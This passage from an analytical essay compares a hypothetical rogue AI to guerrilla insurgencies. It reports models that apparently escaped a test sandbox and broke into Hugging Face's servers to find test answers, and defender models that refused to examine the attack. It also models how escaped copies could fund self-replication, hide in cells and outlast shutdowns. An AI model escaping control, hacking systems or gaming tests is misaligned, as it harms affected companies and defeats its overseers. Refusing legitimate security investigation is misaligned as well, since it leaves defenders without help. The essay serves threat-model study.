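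The rebels' columns were separate, but they operated in the same city and shared a reputation. An AI's cells could be on different continents, so a police campaign in one capital would not reach them all. But they would still share a reputation, so a serious attack by one cell could turn every government against the rest.

### Surviving without winning

Of the 24 networked movements on RAND's list, 14 had neither won nor lost by 2006. Thailand's Malay Muslim insurgency, which is still unfinished, shows how long that can last. Two hierarchical groups fought the government from the 1960s and later formed a loose coalition with a splinter group. Malaysia then denied them sanctuary, and within a few years they were no longer serious organisations. The revolt began again around 2001, fought by scattered cells of old members and angry young men. RAND thought these cells could achieve little beyond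 chaos without a central command, but that the army would struggle to dismantle them.

RAND quotes a British army manual on the weakness of purely urban guerrilla campaigns, which is that even if people turn against the government, "there is no plan of how to eliminate the government". A rogue AI in hidden cells could have the same problem. Wijk may well be right that it would be hard to eradicate, but it would need more than survival to threaten a state.

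It might have advantages that rebels lack, and its pursuers might too.

### Copies instead of recruits

Rebels grow by persuading or forcing people to join. An AI grows by starting another copy, which needs no persuading and has all the original's skills. This is probably its greatest advantage over rebels, although every copy needs chips. At the prices used earlier, a copy that runs on eight rented chips costs about $11,700 a month. If the AI spends everything it earns on renting more chips,

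monthly growth rate = (monthly earnings per copy / monthly cost per copy) − 1

If each copy earns about $12,900 a month, the population can grow by 10 percent a month, and if each earns $23,400, it can double. If each copy earns only $10,000, the population shrinks even if nobody is looking for it. Stealing compute would remove this limit but raise the risk of discovery.

### Shared aims and shared flaws

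Rebel movements split over money, strategy and personal rivalry. Copies of one model start with the same aims, so they should be easier to coordinate and harder to turn against each other. They also have no irreplaceable leader like Shining Path's Abimael Guzmán, because any copy could replace any other.

Copies of a rogue AI might not stay alike. The rogue population in *Rogue Replication Timeline* is closer to a criminal underworld than to an insurgency, because people release AIs with different instructions. In that scenario, 70 percent of the rogue AIs just try to earn money, and about 3 percent pursue destructive goals.

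The similarity between copies also helps the defenders, because a trick that makes one copy reveal its location, or a test for detecting its behaviour, will probably work on the others. Wijk's cells would avoid this only if they operated differently from one another, which would make it harder for them to coordinate.

### Speed and AI defenders

Rebels usually need years to win, but AI agents can attack a company and reach their target within days, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. The models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face shut them out two days later but did not know where the attack had come from. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the models were its own.

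These models were trying to get a better test score rather than escape permanently, and OpenAI could switch them off. Even so, speed favours an AI wherever the response depends on people, because one trying to spread at that pace could get through its most vulnerable period before officials had agreed who was responsible for stopping it.

It helps less against defenders who have their own AI. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. But the leading models it tried first refused to examine the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Noqta, 2026). The company switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) notes that the model is Chinese.

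Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender". Wider access would also give attackers more capable models, so it would help only if defenders used them better than attackers did.

The most important difference in the defenders' favour may be that they can use AI themselves, because legitimate companies have vastly more compute than a rogue AI could rent. But the rogue AI might be more capable than any model the defenders have, for instance if it escaped before its release. The defenders' AI might also share the rogue AI's aims. If the defence relied on copies of the same model, it could fail all at once, whereas Batista's soldiers deserted a few at a time.

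### Nothing to govern

Two differences from rebels would help a rogue AI survive if its only goal were to keep running. Rebels who want power must eventually hold territory and govern it, which brings them into the open, but the AI would never have to. Governments also couldn't weaken it by offering people better services, as they can with rebels who depend on villagers.

Unless a rogue AI had robots or a great many human helpers, it would depend on the society it was fighting. Its opponents would own the power stations and chip factories it needed, and their staff would do the repairs. Guerrillas can still find food after a state collapses, but an AI that brought down the power grid would probably shut itself down too.

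### Who would sign a settlement?

Many of the mixed outcomes in RAND's data were settlements, which work partly because rebels are people who can go home. Uruguay freed its last Tupamaro prisoners in 1985, and one of them, José Mujica, became president in 2010.

A government could not make the same bargain with an AI. The AI could agree to shut down its copies but keep one on a disk, and nobody could prove that it hadn't. If the bargain gave each copy a vote or a server, the AI could get more of them by copying itself. The AI would also have reason to distrust the government, which could switch off its machines once the AI revealed them.

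*Rogue Replication Timeline* ends with a treaty, overseen by superintelligent AIs, that divides the world into two politically balanced halves. This assumes that both sides trust the overseers, which is the hardest part of the problem. Without that trust, there would be no settlement. A small AI would suffer most, because the government would have no reason to stop hunting it. If the AI were large, both sides could be stuck in a conflict that neither knew how to end.

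### The growth model with copying

In the earlier model of strikes and recruits, an insurgency grew only because force harmed civilians. An AI could grow without that. Let I be the number of copies and c the rate at which they multiply each month. Then

monthly change = c × I + strikes × [r × (1 − m) − m]

As before, m is the share of strikes that hit their target, and r is the number of recruits that each mistake creates. A strike is now the shutdown of one server. Growth stops when

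m = [r + (c × I) / strikes] / (1 + r)

The table keeps the earlier values of 100 strikes a month and r = 0.25, and the earlier assumption that m = I / (I + 400):

| Copies | Expected hit rate | Hit rate needed if c = 0 | Hit rate needed if c = 5% | Hit rate needed if c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
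| 400 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | impossible |

With copying, the hit rate needed to stop growth rises with the population instead of staying at 0.20. If the copying rate is 5 percent a month, a small population grows to about 140 copies and stays there, but one that has passed about 1,460 keeps growing. Above about 9.5 percent a month, the expected hit rate is never high enough, so the AI grows from any starting size.

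Extra strikes help here, unlike in the original model. Doubling shutdowns from 100 to 200 a month is enough to offset a doubling of the AI's copying rate from 5 to 10 percent.

The value of r should also be lower for an AI. The owner of a server shut down by mistake may be furious, but the mistake doesn't create a new copy of the AI. If r is 0 and c is 10 percent, 100 shutdowns a month will eliminate any population below 600, while larger ones will keep growing. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI is found early.

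These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured c for a rogue AI, and the expected hit rate was an invented figure for rebels. In reality, c would fall as the AI ran out of cheap chips and easy ways to get money, and a shared flaw could let investigators find hundreds of copies at once.

### Nuisance, threat or contained

People who write scenarios about rogue AI disagree about how far it would get. Some expect rogue AIs to be a permanent nuisance, living off fraud and stolen compute much as criminal gangs do. *Rogue Replication Timeline* begins this way. In that scenario, governments can't remove all the rogue AIs without closing most data centres, so they suppress the most harmful ones first, with help from AI companies.

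The population in that scenario still rises from about 100,000 in November 2026 to about a million in early 2027. If that takes five months, the population grows by nearly 60 percent a month even after the shutdowns. At eight chips per copy, a million copies would need 8 million chips, more than half of the world's estimated stock at the start of 2026, so the figure is plausible only if most of the copies are small models.

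In darker scenarios, a few copies of a far more capable AI are enough to win. In a Washington war game based on *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, players shut down AI servers around the world after a system went rogue. By one player's account, this took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them find it, and they largely agreed that they had lost.

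On the most optimistic view, companies will use their best models to find and fix security flaws before weaker rogue AIs can exploit them. Chips that can run strong models are also valuable, so their owners have good reason to watch for stolen computing time. This argument is persuasive for large AI companies but less so for hospitals and small firms, which often leave known flaws unfixed for years.

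Much of the disagreement is about whether an escaped AI can keep improving. If it relied on its own few chips, it would fall behind newer models. It could avoid this by stealing those models or by working with copies of itself still running at its developer.

A pause in AI development would also let a rogue AI catch up. Sceptics answer that a world able to organise a pause could also cut off the rogue AI's access to chips. But a pause requires only a few large companies in known locations to stop, and that is easier than finding hidden cells.

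The scenarios also differ in whether the defenders' AI is loyal and stronger than the escaped AIs, and whether governments act before much has gone wrong. The optimistic view holds only if the defenders' AI is both loyal and stronger. In the nuisance view, governments can respond slowly as long as the escaped AIs don't improve much, while in the darker scenarios any delay could be fatal.

### Is war the wrong comparison?

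Given these differences, one could object that wars between humans are the wrong reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds. Rebels can't copy themselves, and none has ever been far more intelligent than everyone hunting them. On this view, a win rate drawn from guerrilla wars is no evidence of a rogue AI's chances, and quoting one makes a guess seem better supported than it is.

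Computer worms and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) are an obvious alternative comparison, because they do copy themselves. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later, although its makers did little with it beyond sending spam and selling fake antivirus software. Police from several countries took down the Emotet botnet in January 2021, but it returned that November. Like the Thai cells, these programs were hard to eradicate but never came close to threatening a state.

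The best reply to the objection is therefore to drop the win rates and keep the mechanisms. Anything that is weak, hunted and dependent on other people's property, human or not, has to avoid informers, find a safe place to operate and replace its losses. Defenders can use those needs to decide where to look. Rebels and botnets each cover only part of the comparison, because a rogue AI could both plan, which botnets can't do, and copy itself, which rebels can't do.

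This reply works best for an AI about as capable as the people and systems pursuing it. A much more capable AI would still need chips and electricity, but it might find ways to get them that no rebel or hacker has thought of. No historical record can show how likely that is.
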